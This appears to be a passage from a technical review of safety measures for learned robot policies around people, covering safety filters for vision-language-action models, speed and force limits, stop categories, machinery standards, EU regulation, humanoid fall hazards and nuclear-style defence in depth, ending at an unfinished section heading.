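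Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and uses the camera image to track the obstacle. The simulation had 624 runs in each of six conditions, one with a stationary obstacle and five with an obstacle moving at 5 centimetres a second.

The table shows the share of runs with a collision and the share in which the policy completed its task. All four studies filtered the same VLA, π0.5.

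| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions without → with filter | Task success without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VLSA* | fixed | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | fixed | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Park and colleagues | moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| Agarwal | mostly moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |

Filtering did not make these policies less useful on average, and with fixed obstacles it made them more successful, perhaps because an arm that knocks over a carton may bury the object it was meant to pick up. But every filter still let through many collisions. The obstacles were placed to make collisions likely, so the rates are a poor guide to the probability of failure on demand at an ordinary parcel station. They do show that a robot can still collide often when its filter has a safety proof.

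The rows are also not directly comparable, because the studies counted collisions differently. When Wilkinson and colleagues re-ran the *VLSA* filter under their own rules, and told it which object was the obstacle, the robot collided in 27.0% of runs and completed 68.1% of tasks. With their own filter, the robot had a third as many collisions but also completed fewer tasks. The share of runs that succeeded without a collision was about the same, at 54.4% for the *VLSA* filter and 52.1% for theirs.

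A filter's average results can also hide scenarios in which it often fails. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports results for the *VLSA* filter by scenario. In one group of eight scenarios, the filter avoided collisions in every run of two scenarios but in only 32% of runs of another.

Agarwal also tried the filter on a small physical arm while a person carried a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without. The 3 contacts in 16 filtered runs are compatible with a true contact rate from about 4% to 46%.

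### Why collisions remain

*VLSA* proves that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the system has identified the right object and the two ellipsoids completely enclose that object and the gripper. Either condition may fail. For example, the program discards the farthest 20% of the measured points as probable noise, so a long handle may stick out of the ellipsoid. The proof covers only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit something. The paper attributes the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors and partly to the unprotected parts of the arm.

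Agarwal's results suggest that better perception would reduce collisions but not eliminate them. Even when the five-ellipsoid filter was given the obstacle's exact shape and position, which no real camera provides, collisions occurred in 14.4% of runs, compared with 25.2% when it relied on camera images. The filter had no ellipsoids for the elbow and upper arm, and it only approximated how the joints would move. It also held each command constant between checks, while the proof assumes continuous correction. The test counted any displacement of the obstacle by more than a millimetre as a collision, so some collisions were slight. In the main test, the filter reduced the share of runs in which the robot touched the obstacle from 53.9% to 13.2%.

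Wilkinson and colleagues' filter avoided collisions in 76.7% of runs when it ignored the object in the gripper, and in 91.2% when it accounted for that object. They trace the remaining collisions to obstacles that no camera captured, objects that slipped in the gripper, and the simulator's use of simplified shapes, larger than the visible ones, to calculate contacts.

The papers differ in how much they claim. Wilkinson and colleagues state a guarantee that holds only if perception never underestimates an obstacle. Park and colleagues call their barrier a practical safety margin instead of a formal certificate, because they simplified the condition that would prove the ellipsoids separate. Agarwal treats the reduction in collisions as an empirical result, because the real system breaks several assumptions of the proof.

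### Policies that fail after a correction

A filter can prevent every collision and still leave a robot that hardly works. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested this on a real robot arm with two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. They trained two vision-language-action models (VLAs) on ordinary demonstrations and ran each setting 20 times.

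Without a safety filter, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 collided in every run. With one, neither ever collided, but π0.5's success rate fell from 30% to 5% on the sponge task and from 45% to 5% on the drawer task. GR00T N1.5's success rate rose from 35% to 40% on the sponge task and fell from 70% to 40% on the drawer task.

The cause is the drift that affects any imitation-learned policy in a closed loop. The filter pushes the arm to one side or lifts it over the obstacle, into positions absent from the demonstrations. The policy then outputs poor actions, and the filter may correct it again. *VLSA* describes the same problem in simulation, where avoiding an obstacle sometimes left the arm too high for the policy to resume the task.

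Huang and colleagues addressed this by varying the demonstrations without collecting more of them. In one version, the demonstrators took curved or sideways paths with no obstacle present. In another, they went over an obstacle or around it on either side. With the filter running, π0.5 then completed 65% to 90% of runs, depending on the task and the type of demonstration, still without a collision.

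The policies still needed the filter after retraining on the broader demonstrations. When the team switched it off in the sponge task, the retrained policies avoided collisions in only 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 35% to 50% of runs with unfamiliar ones. The main comparison had no collisions in 240 filtered runs, but even if those runs count as one sample, the 3/n rule only puts an upper bound of 1.25% on the collision rate.

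Some filters limit the drift by only slowing the arm along the path the policy has already chosen. That keeps the arm in familiar positions, but as Huang and colleagues point out, it can't get the arm past an obstacle on the path.

### Filters that are themselves learned

Barrier functions for collisions use geometry, but no known formula measures how close an open bag is to spilling. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues therefore learn the filter from images in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025). One network compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a second network predicts how an action will change that list. People label whether each recorded image shows a spill. Reinforcement learning then estimates the Hamilton-Jacobi value V for latent states.

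A network trained only on yes-or-no labels for spills gives nearly the same high score to every state until just before a spill, so the filter can't use the score to pick the safer of two actions. The team added a training penalty that makes the score change gradually. They also trained the value estimate on both the task policy's actions and more cautious ones. When they left out the task policy's actions, the filter scored ordinary lifting movements incorrectly, and the robot spilled in 20% of trials.

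In the main test, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets. The team ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Learned filter that switches to a safe policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Learned filter that corrects gradually | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With the switching filter, the robot stalled every time it would otherwise have spilled, while the gradual filter guided the policy towards a better grip. Sixty trials without a spill support an upper bound of about 5% on the spill rate. The paper says that its learned components rule out a formal guarantee. The induction may still be valid for the latent model, but nobody has proved that this model describes the bag accurately or that the estimate of V is correct at every state.

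Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train one filter that takes its safety rule as text, such as an instruction to avoid a particular object, so changing the rule doesn't require a new filter. In experiments with picking and placing, wiping a table and stacking blocks, they found fewer violations and partial transfer to rules absent from the training data. Training also requires a way to detect when a rule has been broken, and they examine vision-language models for this purpose. How well such models recognise hazards is a separate question.

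Conformal prediction could give a learned filter a probabilistic guarantee, which may be the best available for spills. For collisions with a person, it makes more sense to add a learned filter to a geometric filter than to use it as a replacement, because replacing the geometric filter would mean giving up a proof about distances for an estimate from another neural network.

### When no action is admissible

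A filter with a correct safe set always has an acceptable action available in theory, but if a hand suddenly appears from behind a carton, already too close, the optimisation problem has no solution.

When the safety filter fails to find an answer, Agarwal's program carries out the policy's original action and records the event. This keeps an experiment running but removes the protection when the arm is closest to danger. Park and colleagues' filter commands a stop, and Nakamura and colleagues' filter switches to a learned safe policy. For the parcel arm, stopping is the obvious choice, though the arm still needs its full braking distance. The stop shouldn't depend on the computer that has just failed to find an answer, which is one reason industrial robots have separate, certified stop functions.

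### Overcaution

A filter that rejects too many actions lowers throughput and may lead the depot to switch it off. One cause is a coarse map. If the map divides the room into large cubes, a gap between two boxes may look closed. Wilkinson and colleagues found that using one-centimetre cubes throughout the workspace took 262 milliseconds to process, far too slow for moving obstacles. Using three-centimetre cubes throughout and one-centimetre cubes only around the task took 8.5 milliseconds.

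A filter can also make a task impossible by treating the object the robot is supposed to pick up as an obstacle. On one group of tasks, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter lowered success from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the policy kept reaching for objects that the filter blocked it from touching. In their tests on a real arm, the program removes the target from the map. Park and colleagues exclude the object that the attention head points to, or nothing if the signal is unclear.

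Each such exclusion also leaves a gap in the protection. If the worker's hand is resting on the parcel the arm is about to grasp, a program that removes the parcel from the map may remove the hand too. In six of Agarwal's 624 runs with an obstacle that moved 30 centimetres and then stopped, the naming step chose a plausible but wrong phrase, and the filter guarded the wrong object.

### Stale perception

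A safety filter relies on the last measured positions of people and obstacles, so it can fail to prevent collisions if they have since moved. Park and colleagues tested a filter that knew the exact position of each obstacle at the start of a run but never updated it. When the obstacles moved, the robot collided in 71% of runs, hardly better than the 76% without any filter. Updating the positions at every step reduced the collision rate to 27%.

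Updates can be less frequent if the obstacle is slow. In Agarwal's tests, measuring the position once a second worked about as well as measuring it 20 times a second, but measuring it every two seconds raised the collision rate from about 23% to 28%. Those obstacles moved at 5 centimetres a second, or 1.25 centimetres in the quarter of a second between the updates Agarwal chose. A worker walking at 1.6 metres a second would move 40 centimetres in that time.

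The filter can allow for an obstacle's movement since the last measurement by enlarging the obstacle by its maximum speed multiplied by the age of the measurement. With an update every quarter of a second, the parcel arm would have to keep an extra 40 centimetres away from the worker. Wilkinson and colleagues rebuild their map 40 times a second on the real arm, which would reduce the extra distance to 4 centimetres, plus whatever the sensors and brakes add. They also include the obstacle's motion in the barrier inequality, but note that to avoid a fast enough obstacle, the arm would still have to move faster than its motors allow.

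### Switching back to the policy

In the original Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. A parcel arm that stopped at a bad action and stayed stopped would need somebody to restart it many times a day. But if the filter returns control to the policy as soon as the arm is back in the recoverable region, the policy may repeat its mistake, making the arm jerk as control switches between the two controllers.

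Phan and colleagues return control to the learned policy only when the state is well inside the region, or when a simulation shows that the policy could run for a set number of steps without triggering another switch. The condition for returning control affects how smoothly the arm works but not its safety, because the switching rule still checks every action.

They also retrain the policy while the backup is in control, so that it needs fewer interventions later. How the policy learns from its rejected actions makes a large difference. In a test with an inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller has to keep upright, they trained some networks on the backup's action whenever the filter rejected the network's own, and penalised others for the rejected action. They then ran each network from 1,000 starting positions. The penalised networks produced no actions that the filter would have had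 to reject, while every run of the others included at least one, usually within the first 15 or so of 500 steps.

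## Emergency stops, guards and speed limits on robots

Factories used fences, scanners, brakes and stop buttons to protect people from robots long before safety filters existed. Most of these measures work the same way whatever the policy outputs. Like the proofs behind a filter, they depend on certain operating assumptions. Some also lose much of their value if they share a camera or a computer with the policy.

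### Fences and gates

A fence limits where the arm and the worker can be. It needs no sensor or computer, so it works just as well after an engineer retrains the policy or somebody blinds the camera. Its protection depends on the fence being high and strong enough to hold back the arm and anything the arm throws, and on nobody being inside.

Workers have to enter the fenced area to clear jams, so the fence needs a gate with an interlock, a device that ties the arm's motion to the state of the gate. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires the interlock to block hazardous motion until the gate is closed and to trigger a stop when it opens. If a person could reach the arm before it has stopped, the gate must also stay locked until the danger is over. For example, if a parcel arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop, a worker walking at 1.6 metres a second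 can cover 64 centimetres in that time, so a gate closer than that to the arm's reach would need a lock.

A gate interlock detects whether the gate is closed, but not whether someone is still inside. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, which draws on a US regulator's file, describes a February 2019 accident in which an employee troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door. The robotic arm then struck the employee, who went to hospital with ruptured intestines. Putting the restart button outside the fence or a scanner inside it can reduce this risk.

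At the parcel station, the worker would have to open the gate 200 times a day. If the arm stopped for 20 seconds each time, the depot would lose more than an hour of every eight-hour shift, and somebody might eventually tape over the switch. The regulation requires interlocks to be hard to bypass, but a depot where the worker approaches the arm this often will probably look for a way to do without the fence.

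### Speed and separation monitoring

In speed and separation monitoring, a sensor measures how far away people are, and the arm slows down or stops as they come closer. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common arrangement with three zones. The robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down when they enter the yellow one and stops when they enter the red one.

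The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for the smallest permissible distance between a person and the moving robot:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and S_s is the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for how far a hand or arm can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it. Z_d allows for error in the person's measured position, and Z_r for error in the robot's.

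Suppose the parcel arm moves towards the worker at 1.5 metres a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds.

| Movement | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Arm, before it brakes | 1.5 × 0.1 | 0.15 m |
| Arm, while it brakes | ½ × 1.5 × 0.3 | 0.225 m |
| Total before allowances | | 1.015 m |

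The factor of ½ accounts for the robot arm's average speed during even braking, which is half its initial speed. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) makes the same adjustment. Without it, the total would be 1.24 metres. If the sensor could miss the first 20 centimetres of a worker's outstretched arm, and the position errors were 10 centimetres (both figures are illustrative), the robot arm would have to start stopping when the worker was 1.3 metres away.

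The worker's walking accounts for almost two-thirds of the 1.015 metres, so a slow stop adds a lot of distance. An arm that braked at 3 m/s², as in the examples for safety filters, would need half a second to stop, which would increase the distance to about 1.5 metres. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives a distance of about 0.8 metres for a small arm moving at half a metre a second.

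Figures much lower than these are worth checking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 23.6 centimetres, before most allowances, for an arm that has a top speed of 5 metres a second and stops within 5 centimetres in 0.1 seconds. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 metres a second in 0.1 seconds travels 25 centimetres, so the 5-centimetre stopping distance probably applies to a lower speed. Using 25 centimetres in the formula gives about 44 centimetres.

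The same rule can set a speed limit for each distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains. If a is the braking deceleration, solving the formula for the robot's speed, without the allowances, gives

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2aS) − aT_r − v_h.

The parcel arm brakes at 5 m/s². It may approach the worker at up to 0.69 m/s when they are 50 cm apart and up to 0.31 m/s at 30 cm. By 16 cm it must already have stopped.

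This protection assumes that the sensor detects the person and, unless the system measures the person's speed, that nobody moves faster than 1.6 metres a second. It is independent of the policy if a separate laser scanner feeds a separate safety controller that can stop the motors. If the protection uses the policy's own camera, glare that hides a worker from the policy will also hide the worker from the protection.

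### Limits on force and power

A worker who often has to reach past the arm would keep stopping it under separation monitoring. Power and force limiting instead allows contact that is too gentle to injure. ISO/TS 15066 lists maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body. The speed limit derived from these maximums also depends on the robot's mass and shape, according to *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022).

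The calculation treats the body as a spring of stiffness k. If the robot's moving parts have an effective mass m_r and the body part has an effective mass m_h, the energy that goes into the spring is ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h. A spring compressed with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives

v_max = F_max / √(μk).

Suppose the force limit is 150 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, and the effective masses of the arm and torso are 10 and 40 kilograms. The arm may move at up to 0.34 metres a second. If it picks up a 20-kilogram parcel, the speed limit drops to 0.23 metres a second. At its working speed of 1.5 metres a second, the empty arm would hit with about 670 newtons, more than four times the force limit. The parcel arm would therefore have to slow down a lot, but not stop, whenever someone is near.

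The formula assumes that the body part can move away, but a hand trapped between the gripper and the belt can't, and the motors may keep pressing on it. The formula also assumes blunt contact. The corner of a crate concentrates the same force on a much smaller area of skin, so a test result for the bare gripper may not hold for everything the gripper will carry.

Force limiting doesn't require a view of the worker, so it still works if a carton hides the worker's hand. Using position and torque sensors in the joints, a safety controller separate from the policy's computer can cap the robot's speed and stop the motors when the force rises.

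### Protective stops and emergency stops

A scanner, light beam or gate switch triggers a protective stop automatically, while a person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. Both limit how long a dangerous motion can continue after the trigger. IEC 60204-1, the standard on the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories.

| Stop category | What happens | Result at the parcel arm |
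|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off immediately | The brakes clamp, and the arm may leave its planned path |
| 1 | The motors bring the arm to rest, then the power goes off | The arm stops under control and the brakes hold it |
| 2 | The motors bring the arm to rest and the power stays on | The arm holds its position and can resume quickly |

A category 2 stop suits a station with 200 approaches a day, because the arm can start again as soon as the worker has left. But it relies on the motors and their electronics to keep the arm still. The European Union's regulation therefore requires the machine to monitor the standstill whenever a stop leaves the power on. For an emergency stop, IEC 60204-1 allows only categories 0 and 1, both of which end with the power off.

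Neither kind of stop should have to pass through the policy's computer, so industrial robots use dedicated circuits or a separate safety controller.

### Why a button is too slow

Suppose the gripper is 30 centimetres from the worker's hand and the policy suddenly sends it toward the hand at 1.5 metres a second, so that it arrives in 0.2 seconds. If the worker needs one second to notice the motion, understand it and press the button, the gripper could travel 1.5 metres in that time and almost another 40 centimetres before stopping. Even a colleague who already has a thumb on the button and reacts in a quarter of a second would be too late, because the gripper could travel 75 centimetres before stopping.

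The emergency stop button helps with longer-lasting dangers, such as an arm that is pinning someone against the belt or one that keeps repeating a bad movement. It depends on somebody watching, so it is poor protection for a worker alone on a night shift. The European regulation allows emergency stops only as a backup to other protective measures.

### Brakes and light construction

Many industrial robots have brakes that hold the arm up when the power goes off. Springs close the brakes and electricity holds them open, so a power cut applies them automatically. They limit how far the arm moves after a stop, as long as they aren't worn and the load is within their rating. They work independently of the policy, but they hold only the joints. A suction gripper may lose its vacuum in a power cut and drop a 20-kilogram box on a worker's foot. The European rules on power failure cover this danger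 too, and require that no part of the machine, nor anything it is holding, fall or fly off.

A light, slow arm with weak motors is safer even before any protective device acts. The regulation requires manufacturers to design hazards out where they can, then protect people against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings and training. Brad Porter, founder of the robot maker Cobot, told The Wall Street Journal that his company's wheeled robots move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. A limit built into the motors and gears applies whatever software the robot runs. But it reduces performance, since an arm too weak to break a wrist may also be too weak to lift the heavier parcels.

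### How reliable a protective function has to be

Sensors, safety controllers and switches can fail as well. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades protective functions from performance level (PL) a to PL e, each corresponding to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect, for instance when a relay sticks in the position that keeps the motors on. The last column applies the upper end of each range to the parcel station, which runs 2,000 hours a year.

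| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At worst, one every |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 5 years |
| PL b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 50 years |
| PL c | 1 to 3 in a million | 170 years |
| PL d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 500 years |
| PL e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 5,000 years |

Engineers calculate these figures from failure records of simple parts such as relays and valves, and add a second channel or automatic self-tests where one part isn't reliable enough. A learned policy has no comparable parts, so its failure rate can't be calculated this way. Testing it directly would take three million failure-free hours, or 1,500 years at one parcel station, to support the upper limit for PL d under the 3/n rule.

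A dangerous failure removes a protection, and causes harm only if someone then needs that protection. The levels describe only faults in the equipment, and a scanner that is working correctly can still miss a hand behind a carton.

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation and the system built around it. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, and that the new edition incorporates ISO/TS 15066. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* also lists cybersecurity requirements among the additions.

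IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists some of Part 2's default levels. A protective stop needs PL d, as does the function that holds a robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres a second. An emergency stop needs only PL c, which fits its role as a backup.

The standard also divides robots into two classes. Jacek Taczała of the robot maker Mitsubishi Electric explains that a Class I robot has a mass of at most 10 kilograms, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 millimetres a second. An arm that moves at 1.5 metres a second belongs in Class II. The classes concern the robot's design and not its use, so a Class I robot can still be dangerous in a particular job, such as one where it holds a knife.

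People can easily read too much into certificates for the same reason. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1 arm, which works without a fence and can move at up to 10 metres a second, had been certified to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with every safety function at PL d. The arm detects objects with built-in sensors and adjusts its speed. The certificate is meaningful evidence about the arm, but ISO (2025) states that Part 1 treats a robot as an incomplete machine, so whoever installs the arm still has to assess the gripper, the parcels and the layout of the station.

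### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power makes the parcel arm safe because its base is bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. "If you do that with a humanoid, it can fall over and crush you," Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore said of cutting the power, in the Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished.

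An 80-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 90 centimetres above the floor releases about 700 joules if it falls flat. That is roughly 60 times the kinetic energy of a 10-kilogram arm moving at 1.5 metres a second. The falling robot can also hit someone standing almost its own height away.

A category 0 stop may therefore cause the injury it was meant to prevent. The European regulation requires emergency stops to work without creating additional risks, which is hard to do if the robot falls. But leaving the power on means relying on the motors, the sensors and the balance software, which may itself be a learned policy. Kiến Thức's *Robot Nga gây tranh cãi khi lao về phía khách hàng*, a Vietnamese article on an incident in a Russian shop, describes the same dilemma after a collision. Cutting the motors may make the robot fall, but leaving them on may let a faulty algorithm keep it moving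 with a lot of energy.

One compromise, similar to a category 1 stop, is for the robot to crouch or kneel before switching off its motors. If that took two seconds, a person walking towards the robot would cover 3.2 metres, so the robot would need far more clear space around it than the parcel arm does. The robot also has to be able to crouch just after something has gone wrong.

Neura Robotics has planned for that case, its founder, David Reger, told The Wall Street Journal. When the company's 80-kilogram 4NE1 detects a fault, such as a knee joint that no longer responds, it first tries to regain its balance. If that fails, it collapses onto itself like a demolished building. This should shrink the area in which it can hit someone, but the robot presumably needs enough working joints to steer the collapse, and the article in Mint gives no test results. Dexmate avoids the problem with a wheeled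 base that holds the battery and electronics, keeping the centre of mass low. Such a robot can stop in the ordinary way, but it can't climb stairs.

Existing standards do not deal with this hazard. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, says that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stands stably by itself. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply to industrial sites. Research may not fill the gap quickly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards.

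A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include humanoids, four-legged robots and wheeled balancing robots. According to ZDNet Korea (2026), ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, said they aim to publish it around May 2028. ISO has sent out a committee draft for comment. A second part, on how to install and use such robots, is to follow. Agility plans to put its humanoid Digit 5 on general sale at the end of 2027, before the first part is due.

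### Recent incidents

Several humanoids have moved dangerously in public in 2026. A Wall Street Journal article, which Mint republished, mentions one that danced out of control in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Makers told the newspaper in the summer that they knew of no one a humanoid had seriously injured or killed.

In August, a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing lay on the floor thrashing its arms and legs while staff tried to shut it down. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) says that it had reportedly lost the connection to its remote control. The European regulation already covers this kind of failure, requiring that a lost wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. Since the robot was on the floor and could not fall, cutting its power would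 have been a reasonable response.

Accounts of a robot's kick in China in September are less consistent. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China* describes a public demonstration in which the robot kicked the remote control out of its engineer's hands, and he picked it up and regained control. HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* (2026) apparently describes the same event, but places it in a laboratory in Shaoxing and says the kick struck the engineer's phone. Neither report mentions an injury, and Khaama Press says nobody had announced a cause.

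In the Russian case, a customer in an electronics shop in Saratov pushed a humanoid robot, which moved towards him making kicking motions until staff stopped it. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) lists the robot's programming, its contact sensors and a remote operator as possible explanations. According to Kiến Thức, an automatic attempt to regain balance can look like an attack.

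None of these reports establishes that a learned policy chose the movement, and viral videos can't show how often such failures happen. But in these incidents, people stood within a robot's reach with little to protect them except a remote control. ISO 25785-1 probably wouldn't have applied to most of these incidents, because it excludes workplaces open to the public and robots whose travel is entirely under an operator's remote control.

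### Machine-learned safety functions in European law

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, says there is no period when manufacturers can choose between the two.

The regulation has a special category for safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a third party has to assess these systems before they go on sale. The rule covers both separate safety components and systems built into a machine. If the depot's arm stopped only because a neural network recognised the worker in a camera image, that network would be performing a safety function.

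It is less clear whether a network that no longer learns after installation is "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition. It reads the term as covering most systems trained by machine learning, because training shaped their behaviour even if nothing changes afterwards. Intertek sells assessments, so it benefits from a broad reading, but a manufacturer who assumes the narrow one risks being wrong.

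A policy that only sorts parcels, while a conventional scanner and safety controller protect the worker, isn't performing a safety function in this sense. This gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep the policy separate from the safety system. The policy may still be subject to other rules. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and operates with some autonomy, its control system must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space. This rule allows no failure rate, so it is in effect a worst-case requirement. Test runs of the policy can't prove that the requirement is met, but a mechanical end stop can ensure that the machine stays within its movement space.

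Such a machine must also allow people to correct it at any time. If its safety system is software-based, it must record data on safety-related decisions, and those records must be kept for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover behaviour changes that are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale.

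The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the regulation exempts machinery from the full set of high-risk requirements in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission must instead write equivalent AI-specific requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028.

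Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that the change takes AI-powered safety components out of the direct scope of binding rules designed for AI. Less time may be lost than it seems, because the new date is also when the AI Act's high-risk rules for such products start to apply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, says that the protection will depend on what the Commission writes, and that the Machinery Regulation does not yet have harmonised standards on AI, the technical standards that manufacturers can follow to show compliance. Until it does, manufacturers may use those adopted under the AI Act. The regulation's general safety requirements apply in full from January 2027.

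## Layered protection in nuclear power and aviation

Each protective function around an industrial robot has its own standard and its own failure rate. Nuclear engineers and aircraft designers have spent decades working on how to arrange such functions in layers so that no single mistake or broken part defeats them all.

The nuclear industry calls its approach defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) quotes the US regulator's principle that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". The number of layers can mislead, however, because one event can disable several of them, which is called a common-cause failure. The paper describes an example from January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which had four safety mechanisms.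 The fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, leaving only a low-voltage switch to prevent an explosion.

### Five levels and four barriers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides defence in depth into five levels. Each level after the first has to handle failures of the one before it. The last column gives a loose equivalent for the parcel arm.

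| Level | Purpose | At a reactor | At the parcel station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation | Cautious design, good materials, trained staff | A light, slow arm and a well-trained policy |
| 2 | Detect and correct deviations | Controls that bring temperature and pressure back into range | A safety filter that corrects the policy's actions |
| 3 | Control the accidents the designers planned for | Automatic shutdown and emergency cooling | A scanner that triggers a protective stop |
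| 4 | Limit a severe accident | Measures to keep molten fuel inside the containment | A force limit that makes contact less harmful |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a release | Evacuation, iodine tablets, food controls | First aid |

Four physical barriers also separate the radioactive material from the public: the ceramic fuel pellets, the sealed metal tubes around them, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building. These barriers are not fully independent, because overheated fuel can damage them one after another. The tubes react with steam and release hydrogen, the pellets melt, the molten material can melt through the vessel, and burning hydrogen or rising pressure can break open the containment building.

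### Single failures and voting

A reactor's safety systems have to meet the single-failure criterion, which requires each system to do its job even if any one of its components fails. Designers usually apply it with one channel already out of service for maintenance. The criterion covers only one failure at a time, but it is a worst-case requirement because that failure can be in the component that matters most, however reliable that component is.

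Designers meet the criterion with redundant channels, which are separate sets of sensors and electronics that vote on whether to act. *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* (Welbourne) describes a typical system, in which a channel votes for a shutdown when a signal such as the coolant temperature passes a threshold. The British reactor Sizewell B has two protection systems with four channels each. Either system acts when two of its channels vote to act (Betts and Welbourne, 1992, *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*).

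Suppose each channel misses one real emergency in 100 and raises a false alarm in one quiet month in 100, and the channels fail independently.

| Votes needed to shut down | Real emergencies missed | Quiet months with a false shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 of 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 25 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 million |

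Two-out-of-four voting improves on a single channel in both columns, which explains its popularity. It also allows one channel to be switched off for maintenance. Two of the remaining three must then agree, and the system misses about one emergency in 3,400.

The figure of 1 in 250,000 is too optimistic for a real system, because the channels don't fail independently. Welbourne puts the limit for redundant systems at a pfd of about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, however many channels they have. Beyond that point, the main causes of failure are errors in the requirements, design or manufacture, along with fires and earthquakes, all of which can affect every channel together. Channels that run identical software, for example, share its errors. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp cite the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose two inertial reference units ran the same program. A number grew too large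 for the space the program had reserved for it, which shut down the backup unit and, moments later, the active one.

### Systems that work without power

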